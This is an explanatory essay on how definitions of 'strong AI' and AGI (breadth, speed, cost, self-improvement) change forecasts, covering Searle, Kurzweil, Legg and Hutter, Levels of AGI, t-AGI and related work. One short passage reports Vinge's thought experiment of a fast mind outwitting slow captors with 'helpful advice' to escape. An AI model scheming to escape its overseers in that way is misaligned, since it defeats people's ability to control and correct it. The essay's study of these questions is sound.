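# Does "strong AI" mean fast and cheap AI, or only broadly capable AI? How the definition changes forecasts

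## What "strong AI" has meant and what is in dispute

"Strong AI" has two meanings. In the philosophy of mind, it is the thesis that a computer running the right program has a mind. In forecasting and popular writing about technology, it is a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Most researchers and companies now call such a machine "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), though many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

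People who predict when strong AI will arrive nearly always use the term for a machine, but they don't all mean the same kind of machine. A computer could have every ability of a human professional and still take weeks to do an afternoon's work, or cost more to run than a space programme. Writers disagree about whether such a computer would count as strong AI.

Two forecasters who agree on how fast the technology will improve can still predict different years for strong AI because they define it differently. One may mean a machine that can do whatever a person can do, and the other a machine that can do it for an ordinary wage. An onlooker may think they disagree about the technology. Adding a condition to a definition can only make the predicted date later or leave it unchanged, and the length of any delay depends on the condition.

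### Searle's thesis about minds

The phrase "strong AI" comes from philosophy. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, distinguished it from "weak" AI. On the weak view, a computer is a tool for studying the mind, useful for stating hypotheses precisely and testing them. On the strong view, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". As Searle described it, the strong view holds both that such a computer literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them.

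His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. A human reader knows whether he ate the hamburger even though the story never states it, and Schank's program could produce answers of that sort.

Searle replied with the thought experiment known as the Chinese room. He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with Chinese symbols and a set of rules in English for matching symbols to other symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. The rules play the part of a computer program. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running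 a program cannot be enough for understanding.

Philosophers still argue over whether Searle was right, and some of the replies depend on how slowly the man in the room would work. For forecasters, the strong AI thesis is interesting because it requires so little. The program need not be broadly capable: Schank's dealt with simple stories, and Searle said that his argument applied equally to ELIZA, an early chatbot. Nor does it need to be fast. Searle imagines the program running on water pipes with valves, and cites a design for a computer made of small stones and a roll of toilet paper. Such a computer would be absurdly slow, but he doesn't object to its speed. He objects that stones and paper are the wrong kind of stuff to have a mind. He doesn't discuss the price of running any of these systems.

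Searle treats wide ability as evidence of a mind, not as part of what "strong AI" means. He grants that if a robot behaved just like a human being over a large range of situations, people would reasonably credit it with a mind until they learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

So a machine that did all human work would not vindicate strong AI in Searle's sense if all it did was run a program, while a believer in strong AI could have claimed in 1980 that it already existed, in a program that answered questions about hamburgers. Nor can anyone forecast a date for it, since a thesis is true or false and does not arrive in a particular year. (Searle's abstract does contain a hint of the later usage: "strong AI" appears there in brackets as a label for the attempt to create a mind artificially.)

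### Kurzweil's machines

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil uses "strong AI" for a future technology and contrasts it with "narrow AI", a system that performs one specific function as well as a person or better. This contrast is about how much a machine can do, whereas the one between strong and weak AI was about what people claimed about a program. A summary on Kurzweil's website of *Long Live AI* (2005), his article for the business magazine Forbes, describes "strong" AI as machine intelligence "with the full range of human intelligence".

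Kurzweil illustrates his threshold with a cartoon in which a man writes signs naming things only people can do. The signs for chess and reading electrocardiograms are already on the floor. Those still on the wall include reviewing a movie, holding a press conference and translating speech, which Kurzweil thought were the hardest because they need a human grasp of language. Once those come down, he writes, "we'll have Turing-level machines, and the era of strong AI will have started". "Turing-level" refers to Alan Turing's test, in which a machine must convince a human judge in conversation that it is a person. Kurzweil expected a machine to pass around 2029.

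Kurzweil treats machine speed as a consequence of reaching this threshold, not as part of it. He argues that once a computer matches the "subtlety and range" of human intelligence, it will far surpass it, because machines, unlike people, can pool their memory and computing power and copy learned skills to one another. In his account, an education that takes a person twenty years might take a machine weeks.

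He also expects self-improvement to follow, but with a delay, unlike writers who think it would begin at once. He compares a machine that has just passed Turing's test to a hundred people from a shopping mall who are asked to improve human intelligence. They would not get far, and thinking faster would not immediately help. A hundred artificial scientists and engineers, and later a million, all running much faster than biological humans, could do much more. This delay is why he expects strong AI around 2029 but the vast expansion of intelligence that he calls the Singularity only in the mid-2040s.

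However, Kurzweil is not entirely consistent about speed. He also defines intelligence as "the ability to solve problems with limited resources, including limitations of time". By that standard, a machine that took a century to solve each problem would be less intelligent than a person who took a day.

Kurzweil's forecast in the Forbes article includes a price, although his threshold for strong AI does not. He estimates that a functional equivalent of the brain needs about 10 quadrillion calculations a second, and he expected that much computing power to be available for $1,000 by around 2020. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer could already perform 100 trillion when he wrote. On his figures, a rich enough buyer could have assembled the raw computing power in 2005 from a hundred such machines, leaving aside the software and the difficulty of making them work as one. The 2020 date is therefore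 his estimate of when the hardware would become cheap.

### Artificial general intelligence

Mark Gubrud used the rival term, "artificial general intelligence", before it became popular, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future arms races. His first condition includes speed. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The systems did not have to be conscious, so his definition is very different from Searle's.

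Gubrud included speed in his definition because he feared an arms industry and a war machine that could run themselves, without workers who tire or resist, and with very little time for anyone to react. A machine that needed a month to plan a battle would not have worried him. But the speed condition is ambiguous. A computer's parts can run as fast as the brain's, yet the computer can still take longer than a person to finish a job if it works inefficiently. Gubrud compares the speed of the hardware, noting that electronic signals travel about a million times faster than those of neurons, whereas an employer or a general would care how long the job takes.

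Gubrud also discusses cost and self-improvement, but not as part of his definition. He expected computers to overtake brains "on a per-cost basis" within a few decades, and thought that systems with human-level knowledge and reasoning could help improve themselves. Both are predictions about AGI, and a machine could meet his definition even if neither came true.

Few people took up the term at the time. The newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)* dates its spread to 2002 and credits two AI researchers, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, with coining it, though they only revived it, since Gubrud's paper had already used it. Goertzel wanted a title for a book and a banner for researchers who were tired of single-purpose programs. He loosely defined it as having some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts", and the ability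 to learn to solve problems unforeseen when the system was made. In 2008, Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Neither definition limits how long the system can take or how much it can cost.

The revival therefore emphasized generality and dropped Gubrud's speed condition. That condition had a long history, and speed was a large part of what mattered to Turing. In 1947, as the same essay recounts, he spoke of machines that could do any job of a "human computer" (a clerk who did calculations) in one ten-thousandth of the time.

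Later definitions focused on work, which implicitly brought back speed and price. Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer, proposed an "employment test" that measures the fraction of human jobs machines can perform acceptably. An employer would hardly accept bookkeeping that was finished years late, so the test includes some standard of speed. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", where "outperform" might mean better results, or better results for the money. Other usage requires greater capability. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, uses "strong AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably for an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant domain. A reader using that definition would expect strong AI to arrive later than Kurzweil's threshold implies.

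### Four possible requirements

Leaving minds aside, these writers disagree about four properties.

Breadth is the range of tasks that a system can do to a given standard, regardless of how much time or money it takes. Running speed is how long the system takes to do a task, compared with a skilled person. Running cost is the price of using the finished system to do a task, excluding the cost of training it. Either cost can be high while the other is low. For example, a developer might spend billions on training and then a few cents on each job. Self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, with little or no human help.

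Any one of these properties is conceivable without the others, but in practice they are connected. A developer can often make a system faster by spending more on hardware, and a system broad enough to do every human job can by definition do an AI researcher's job. The second connection is a reason to treat self-improvement as a result of breadth, but it doesn't establish whether the research would be quick or affordable.

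### What machines could do and what people use them for

People also confuse feasibility (whether something could be done) with adoption (whether it is in use). METR's *AGI*, an overview of definitions by a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, notes that some definitions use economic effects instead of capabilities. Its examples are $100 billion in profits and 10% annual growth in the world economy. A forecast based on such a definition predicts when AI will be adopted, since a capable machine kept in a laboratory would earn nothing.

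METR defines AGI by what the system does, as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. It treats the effect on jobs and wages as an open question that depends partly on adoption rates and regulatory barriers. Nilsson asked what share of jobs machines *can* perform. Changing "can" to "do" would turn his question into a test of adoption, which might be met decades later.

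Running cost affects adoption, but it belongs with feasibility. Whether a machine could do an accountant's work for less than an accountant's wage depends on the machine and the price of electricity and chips. A machine that costs too much to run will not be used, but even if it is cheaper, firms may keep their accountants because of the law, habit or their clients' trust.

### Five test systems

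The five hypothetical systems below illustrate the effect of each requirement. Four have the full range of a human professional's abilities and differ only in speed and price. The fifth can do only AI research. The comparison assumes that a professional costs an employer $100,000 for a 2,000-hour working year, or $50 an hour, and uses a task that takes this person eight hours. The costly system does the work of one such professional for $10 billion a year.

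| System | Range | Speed and price | Time for the task | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The costly | Full professional range | Human speed, $10 billion a year | 8 hours | $40 million |
| The slow | Full professional range | A hundredth of human speed, human wage per unit of work | 800 hours | $400 |
| The matched | Full professional range | Human speed, human wage | 8 hours | $400 |
| The fast and cheap | Full professional range | 30 times faster, 30 times cheaper per unit of work | 16 minutes | About $13 |
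| The narrow research system | AI research only | As the fast and cheap | 16 minutes | About $13 |

The slow system needs more than a month for the task even if it runs day and night. A hundred copies of it would do as much work as the professional for the same money, provided that the work came in separate pieces, but they would not finish any single piece sooner. The fast and cheap system costs $50 per hour of running time, the same as the professional, and is cheaper only because it does thirty hours' worth of the professional's work in that hour.

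Which of the five systems count as strong AI depends on the definition. Searle's definition does not sort them, because nothing in the table bears on whether any of them has a mind. The costly system is strong AI to someone who wants to know whether machines can ever do everything that people do, but an employer would have no use for it at 100,000 times the wage. The narrow research system fails any test of breadth, since it could not run a hotel or draft a will, but within a few years it might design a machine that could.

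## Breadth: what range of tasks makes an AI general

The least demanding definition of strong AI requires only breadth, so a slow, expensive system counts if it can do the same range of tasks as a fast, cheap one.

### The argument for breadth alone

The argument has four steps:

1. "General" is a word about range. In AI its opposite is "narrow", and a chess program remains narrow however fast it plays and however little it costs to run.
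2. The same program can run at different speeds and prices without any change in what it can do.
3. Speed and price improve as chips and engineering improve, so any figure for them belongs to a particular computer in a particular year.
4. A program that was not intelligent last year cannot become intelligent because chips got cheaper.

Speed and price therefore describe a deployment, meaning one installation of a system, while intelligence belongs to the system itself.

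The second step relies on the fact that any sufficiently powerful computer can run a given AI, and can run it faster, slower or with long pauses, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. Similarly, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten mental faculties that a general AI should have and leave out response speed, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. But they consider speed partly cognitive, since a good thinking strategy saves time, and they recommend measuring it alongside the ten faculties.

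For the third step, Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The cost of running the costly system would fall to a professional's wage in a little over eight years, even if its abilities did not improve.

However, this step is weaker than it looks, because better hardware contributes only a factor of about 1.5 a year to the estimate, and more efficient algorithms contribute the other factor of three. An algorithm that reaches the same answers with a third of the computation is arguably a cleverer program, not just the same program on a faster chip. With hardware improvements alone, the costly system's cost would take about 28 years to fall to a professional's wage.

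### A measure with no limit on computation

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the breadth-only view its most exact form. They started from their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula. An "agent" is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An "environment" is anything that responds to those actions with new observations and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. A game of chess, a puzzle or a job can all be written as environments. In slightly simplified notation, an agent's universal intelligence is

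Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is a single environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
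- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.
- Σ (sigma) means that all these weighted rewards are added together, and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess, where it excels, is only one environment with a small weight, and it can do nothing in the others. A simple learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher, because it could exploit some pattern in many environments.

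The weights apply Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more trust. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the emphasis on performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for defining intelligence.

The formula doesn't include the agent's computing time, memory or running cost. It counts time only in turns, and the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. An agent that thinks for a thousand years before each action therefore gets the same score as one that takes the same actions after a second's thought. An agent that learns in fewer turns does score higher, but only because it needs less experience.

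AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. AIXI cannot be run, because no program can compute K for every environment, and even if K were known, the remaining calculations would take far too long.

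Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition of intelligence. They call including a resource limit "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited computation is an unavoidable fact of nature, every real agent already faces it and the definition need not mention it. They suggest that the time limits in Kurzweil's definition are harmlessly redundant in this way. If the limit is not fundamental, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it the more intelligent of the two because its brain is smaller. They still regard efficiency as a key goal of AI research.

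The rat example shows that efficiency doesn't add to intelligence, but not that a system can be intelligent however inefficient it is. Legg and Hutter themselves observe that solving a problem in the very long run might take little intelligence, since an agent could try a vast number of solutions. Their formula penalises an agent that tries them in the environment, where failed attempts lose reward, but not one that tries them in private computation. A student could write a program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation of the game, but no computer could finish choosing its first move.

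Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter answer that they do not care whether an agent is "absurdly inefficient" as long as it succeeds across a huge range of problems.

A forecaster, however, has to assume a finite budget. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, note that researchers already have algorithms that come closer to AIXI the more computation they get, though they are far from practical. With no limit on time or money, one could argue that strong AI has already been written and only lacks a large enough computer. "Human-level at any cost" is therefore worth forecasting only if it means any cost that somebody could actually pay. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes this explicit by defining generality relative to a set of tasks, how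 often each comes up, a measure of success, and a budget of computation, memory and time. The budget can still be enormous, since a large government could afford the costly system's $10 billion a year.

The measure is also hard to use in forecasting because it is a continuous scale with no mark for human level. Legg and Hutter did not know where a person would fall on it. They thought people might even do rather poorly against some learning algorithms, because the brain is specialised for information from human senses. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the score as computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a usable test.

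### Levels of AGI and the employment test

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, classify AI systems by performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with humans, and by generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The paper's examples are their own ratings from 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
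|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

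A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most non-physical tasks, though it can be far better at some. In 2023 ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches many earlier definitions of AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional.

Neither axis covers speed or running cost. Morris and colleagues say that a definition should concern "potential, not deployment", which resembles the breadth-only argument, but they have in mind legal, social and ethical obstacles to using a capable system. They don't say how to treat a system that nobody uses because it costs too much to run. Legg co-wrote this paper and those by Burnell and Genewein, so the fact that all three leave speed and price out of their definitions of AGI is weaker evidence than agreement among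 independent researchers would be.

The grid also leaves much of the definition of breadth unfinished. It has five grades of AI performance but only two columns for generality, whereas *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes several levels of generality. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks or fix the share that a system must pass, though they expect that share to be very high but below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise objects that they describe the properties a test should have but provide no test that anyone could run.

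Nilsson's employment test is easier to state because its result is a single number, the share of jobs that machines can do. But a job consists of many tasks, and a machine that fails at one essential task may be unable to do the whole job. If each job had 20 essential tasks and machines could do 95% of all tasks, with the failures scattered at random, they could do every essential task in only about 36% of jobs (0.95^20). A forecaster who counted tasks would therefore judge the same machines to be much closer to general AI than one who counted jobs.

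The employment test also measures something slightly different from the generality of one system. A thousand narrow programs, each built for one occupation, could pass it together even if none could do a second job.

### Which tasks count

People who define strong AI by breadth disagree most about whether the tasks should include physical work. Morris and colleagues leave it out, partly because robots lag behind software, although they allow that a machine might need a body to learn some mental skills. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose definition they discuss, includes working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen among his five tests. Nilsson's test covers plumbers and nurses as well as accountants. If robots continue to lag, a forecaster who includes physical work should predict a later date than one who doesn't, even if they agree about the software.

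Morris and colleagues object to OpenAI's restriction to economically valuable work because some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no clear market value.

Requiring an AI to do "any task" doesn't help either. Majumdar points out that some tasks are impossible for every computer, such as deciding for any given program whether it will ever stop running. No AI could meet a definition that includes those tasks, and once someone draws up a shorter list, that list determines what counts as "general".

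Burnell and colleagues try to avoid this problem by testing ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They reason that a system with a serious weakness in any of them will fail at some things that most people can do. Their list is still a hypothesis about which faculties matter. François Chollet, an AI researcher, has a more basic objection to adding up test results. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises it, a developer can produce skill with enough training data, so skill alone is not evidence of intelligence.

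### Which people to compare with

"Human-level" could refer to the median adult, a working professional or the best expert. Burnell and colleagues would compare machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition also gives marks for speed, use a well-educated adult, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. METR uses an expert. One definition listed in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires a machine to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

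Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and equate this with Competent AGI in the Levels of AGI grid. But Morris and colleagues, who devised the grid, compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Across thousands of specialised tasks, median human performance is a far easier standard to meet. For example, most adults cannot translate Portuguese, so a machine that knew a few phrases would beat the median adult. To be Competent, it would have to equal the median person who can translate Portuguese.

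Some people argue that the most demanding standards are absurd. A machine that must do whatever any human can do has to match Einstein at physics and a grandmaster at chess. No person could do this, so the definition implies that no human is generally intelligent, even though humans are the usual example of general intelligence. It can also mislead the public, who hear that machines are nowhere near "human level" and may not realise that this level is also far beyond any individual person.

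The usual reply is that a machine equal to the median adult could not do most of what makes human intelligence important. Scientific discovery and new technology, for example, come from people with unusual abilities, and the long-standing warnings and hopes about AGI mostly concern machines that could do such work. A single AI system can also be copied into every occupation at once, so it may be fairer to compare it with a whole workforce than with one worker.

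The objection is right that a standard that excludes every human should not be called "human-level", and that "general" does not mean "outstanding at everything". But the reply is right that a low threshold is little help in forecasting when the large effects will come. One suggested compromise would require a system to do every task on a computer as well as a median person with suitable training for that task. This avoids comparing the system with either a genius or an adult who has never seen the task, but the definition then depends on how long the training lasts.

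### Why the first complete match will be lopsided

Human abilities tend to go together, but machines acquire them in a different order. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, decades before computers could hold a sensible conversation. If a definition requires a machine to match people at everything, the machine won't meet it until its weakest skill reaches human level, and by then it will be far ahead of people in many others.

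Suppose that human work consists of ten skills, and that AI reaches human level in one of them in year 0 and in one more each year after that. A forecaster who defines AGI as human-level ability in most of the skills (at least six) will date it to year 5, while one who requires all ten will date it to year 9. By then, AI will have had nine years to improve beyond human level in its first skill.

The real gap could be smaller, because some skills have a ceiling (sums can't be more than correct) and developers may concentrate on their systems' weak points. But Genewein and colleagues say that current models are already superhuman in many respects, and conclude that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks even under their median standard. This requires only that later systems keep earlier systems' abilities, even if those abilities don't improve.

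The matched system, which equals a professional at everything and exceeds one at nothing, is therefore a convenient but unrealistic simplification. Someone who expects the first AGI to resemble a competent colleague will probably underestimate it in some areas and, if the definition requires competence at only most tasks, overestimate it in others. The order in which AI gains skills may also matter for safety. Morris and colleagues warn that a system with strong knowledge of chemical engineering and weak ethical reasoning could be dangerous.

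### The test systems

If breadth is the only requirement, all four of the broad systems are strong AI, despite the costly system's $40 million bill and the slow system's 800 hours. In the Levels of AGI grid, all four would be at least Competent AGI. The narrow research system would be in the narrow AI column with Deep Blue.

Changing the tasks or the comparison group affects all four systems in the same way. None of them qualifies if the definition includes physical work, unless it has a robot body, or if the definition requires the ability of the best expert in every field. The choice of breadth can shift the predicted date of strong AI by years, but it does not distinguish the costly system from the fast and cheap one.

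Some tasks have built-in time limits, which is a problem for the slow system. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which must identify hazards quickly as well as correctly. At a hundredth of human speed, the slow system would take 100 seconds to react to something a driver notices in one. Anyone who defends a definition based on breadth alone must either exclude such tasks or accept that the slow system cannot do everything a person can.

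## Speed: whether an AI that thinks slowly counts

If speed mattered only for tasks with built-in time limits, such as driving, the slow system would fail those tasks and pass the rest. Some philosophers argue that speed is part of intelligence itself. If they are right, the slow system would not be strong AI, however good its work was.

### Minds too slow for their surroundings

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that speed matters in "Fast Thinking", a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that replies to Searle. A predator would catch an animal that needed an hour to notice it, however sophisticated the animal's reasoning. Dennett concludes that a mind too slow to keep up with its surroundings is not intelligent in practice. He thinks a brain matters for its power to control a body in real time. On this view, Searle's computer made of stones and toilet paper falls short because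 it would be too slow.

Suppose that the man in Searle's Chinese room needs a trillion steps to produce a reply and performs one step a second. Each reply would take about 32,000 years. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) draws on work by the computer scientist Ian Parberry to argue that this slowness undermines the thought experiment. Nobody outside would mistake such a slow room for a Chinese speaker, so Searle would have no appearance of understanding to explain away.

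In 1990, Paul and Patricia Churchland replied to Searle in *Scientific American* with a parody called the luminous room. A sceptic wants to refute the theory that light is electromagnetic waves. He waves a magnet around in a dark room, which produces such waves, sees nothing, and declares the theory false. He sees nothing because his arm moves back and forth only once or twice a second, while visible light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second. In the same way, a man shuffling symbols by hand may look nothing like a mind, even if the same process would amount to understanding if it were much larger and faster.

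Searle answered that the two cases differ because physics explains how waves of the right frequency produce the effects of light, while symbols have no physical powers of their own at any speed. He is right that the Churchlands don't show that speed produces understanding, and nobody has found a frequency at which thought begins. But they offered the luminous room mainly as a warning against relying on intuition, and it works as one. The analogy even gives some support to the idea that a slow system could have a mind, since the magnet's waves are electromagnetic, like light, but their frequency is too low for anyone to see.

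### Lookup tables and computational complexity

According to the logician Alasdair Urquhart, whom Šekrst and Skansi cite, Searle and the Churchlands both neglected how much computation their imagined systems would need. The question is easiest to see with Ned Block's imagined machine, which finds every reply in a giant table. Block devised it in 1981 to argue that a machine could talk as sensibly as a person and still have no more intelligence than a toaster.

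The table would be too large to build. By a common estimate, each letter of ordinary English carries about one bit of information, so a conversation of 300 letters, or roughly 60 words, carries about 300 bits. A table with a row for every such conversation would need about 2^300 rows, or 10^90, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that a gap this large is effectively a difference in kind. Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, n. If a program's running time grows as n², a form of polynomial growth, doubling the length of the conversation quadruples the running time. The number of rows in the table grows exponentially, as 2^n, so doubling the length squares the number of rows, from 10^90 to about 10^180. Aaronson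 compares the difference to that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

Some of Searle's critics use this difference against him. They agree that a giant table would understand nothing, but argue that a program small enough to exist could not store all its replies in advance and would have to work them out. They think the only plausible explanation of how it did so would include representations of concepts and an ability to learn and reason, which are much of what people expect to find in a mind.

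Aaronson finds this reply interesting but is reluctant to endorse it. It implies that two programs could give identical answers but only one be conscious, because it was the efficient one. He concludes more narrowly that a computer could in principle pass any Turing test of limited length, because the table is finite. Anyone who believes that no machine will ever pass must therefore argue that passing takes an astronomical amount of computation, which nobody can currently prove.

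However, complexity theory does not exclude the slow system. A hundredfold slowdown stays the same whatever the size of the problem, and Aaronson warns that such modest gaps depend too much on the details of technology to matter philosophically. The theory does not exclude the costly system either, since a large government could afford it. The argument gives good reason to exclude systems that nobody could ever build, but not to require human speed.

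### Slowing a mind down

The main reply to Dennett is that slowing a mind down does not remove its understanding. Correspondence chess players may take days over a move, and nobody thinks they understand the game less well than people who play with a clock. Suppose someone's brain, body and surroundings all ran at a hundredth of their normal speed. She would have the same conversations and notice nothing odd. If her surroundings alone then returned to normal speed, she would be helpless, but her thoughts would be the same as before. Dennett's practical intelligence is therefore a relation between a mind and its environment, so a mind can lose it without changing.

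Šekrst and Skansi accept part of this reply despite their emphasis on efficiency. They think it would be hard to credit a machine with a mind if it took ages to respond, but they deny that slow computation implies a lack of consciousness. For example, an Italian will immediately explain how to make carbonara, while someone from India may need to think about it. Speed isn't sufficient either, since an ordinary computer multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* similarly treats quickness as "a further cognitive virtue," separate from the range of things a mind can think about.

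The reply succeeds as an argument about understanding, but Dennett's point still matters for work. Many jobs require a certain pace even when no single task has a deadline. Suppose a financial analyst spends an hour each day reading the news. The slow system would need 100 hours to read the same material, so it would fall more than three days further behind every day. A hundred copies could divide the reading, but no single copy would have read it all.

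A forecaster can accept both points. A machine could be able to understand finance but still be too slow to keep up with it as an analyst. Dennett's argument doesn't establish a general minimum speed, because the speed needed varies by job.

### Faster and smarter

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge separated speed from ability in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He called a mind that matches a human's but runs much faster "weakly superhuman", and said "strong superhumanity" would need more than a higher clock speed. (His use of "strong" differs from Searle's, which concerns minds, and from the later use of "strong AI" to mean broadly capable AI.) To show the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He evidently expected that it would not, unless someone rewired it first.

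Vinge thought that weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He imagined a person imprisoned by captors who think a million times more slowly, so that one week for the captors would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner. He thought the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that led to escape.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A machine with deeper insight than any scientist would therefore not count as a quality superintelligence if it needed a century for each discovery.

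The fast and cheap system resembles Vinge's weak superhumanity, though it runs only 30 times faster than a person. Speeding up the matched system would produce a system like this, but speed alone would not enable the narrow research system to do a lawyer's work unless it used the extra time to build a broader system or become one.

Vinge's dog shows that speed cannot replace ability, but not that speed is unnecessary. Speed and ability are more closely linked in current AI systems than in dogs. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, note that the best language models can reason about a problem for hours and score well enough to earn gold medals in mathematics and programming olympiads. When longer reasoning produces better answers, a faster machine appears more capable on any test with a time limit because it can do more reasoning before time runs out.

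### Definitions that mention time

Some definitions of AGI mention time without limiting how long the machine may take. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed the best-known example in 2023. To count as a "t-AGI", a system has to outperform the majority of experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert may spend only a fixed time, t, on the task.

| Human time (t) | Examples of tasks at that level |
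|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising an object, answering a trivia question |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, justifying an opinion |
| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, writing a short article |
| 1 day | Writing an insightful essay, negotiating a business deal |
| 1 month | Supervising a large project, making a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Nearly everything |

Under Ngo's definition, only the humans have a time limit. He deliberately set aside how much computation the AI uses and confirmed that it may take any amount of time, though he expected it to need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. If the slow system's work were slightly better than most experts', it would be a one-year AGI, even though it would need almost 23 years, running day and night, to do an expert's 2,000-hour year of work. *What is the t-AGI framework?*, an online explainer, instead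 gives the human and the AI the same amount of time. On that reading, the slow system fails at every value of t, because it does at most a hundredth of the expert's work in the same time.

Ngo's scale assumes that the longer a task takes people, the harder it is for AI, because staying coherent over long periods is difficult. Critics objected that tasks that take people equally long can differ in how hard they are for AI. Summarising an enormous book and inventing a new kind of sensor might both take a person a month, but the invention requires a month of building new concepts. Ngo also argued that people can nearly always divide projects longer than a year into smaller ones. Another critic replied that in mathematics, finding the right division is often the hard part.

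METR's time horizon also measures human time. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, runs an AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the AI's success rate falls as the human time increases. The horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches a chosen success rate, often 50%. A 50% horizon of 40 hours means that the AI would succeed at about half the tasks that take a skilled person a working week, though the AI itself might take ten minutes or two years. The slow system and the matched system have the same time horizon if nobody stops the slow one early.

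Other definitions do require the AI to be fast. The coding milestone in the *AI 2027* scenario requires 30 times human speed, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as roughly ten to a hundred times faster than people.

### Speed as one of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes speed part of a score. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and divides this into ten abilities worth 10% each. A total of 100% counts as AGI.

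| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
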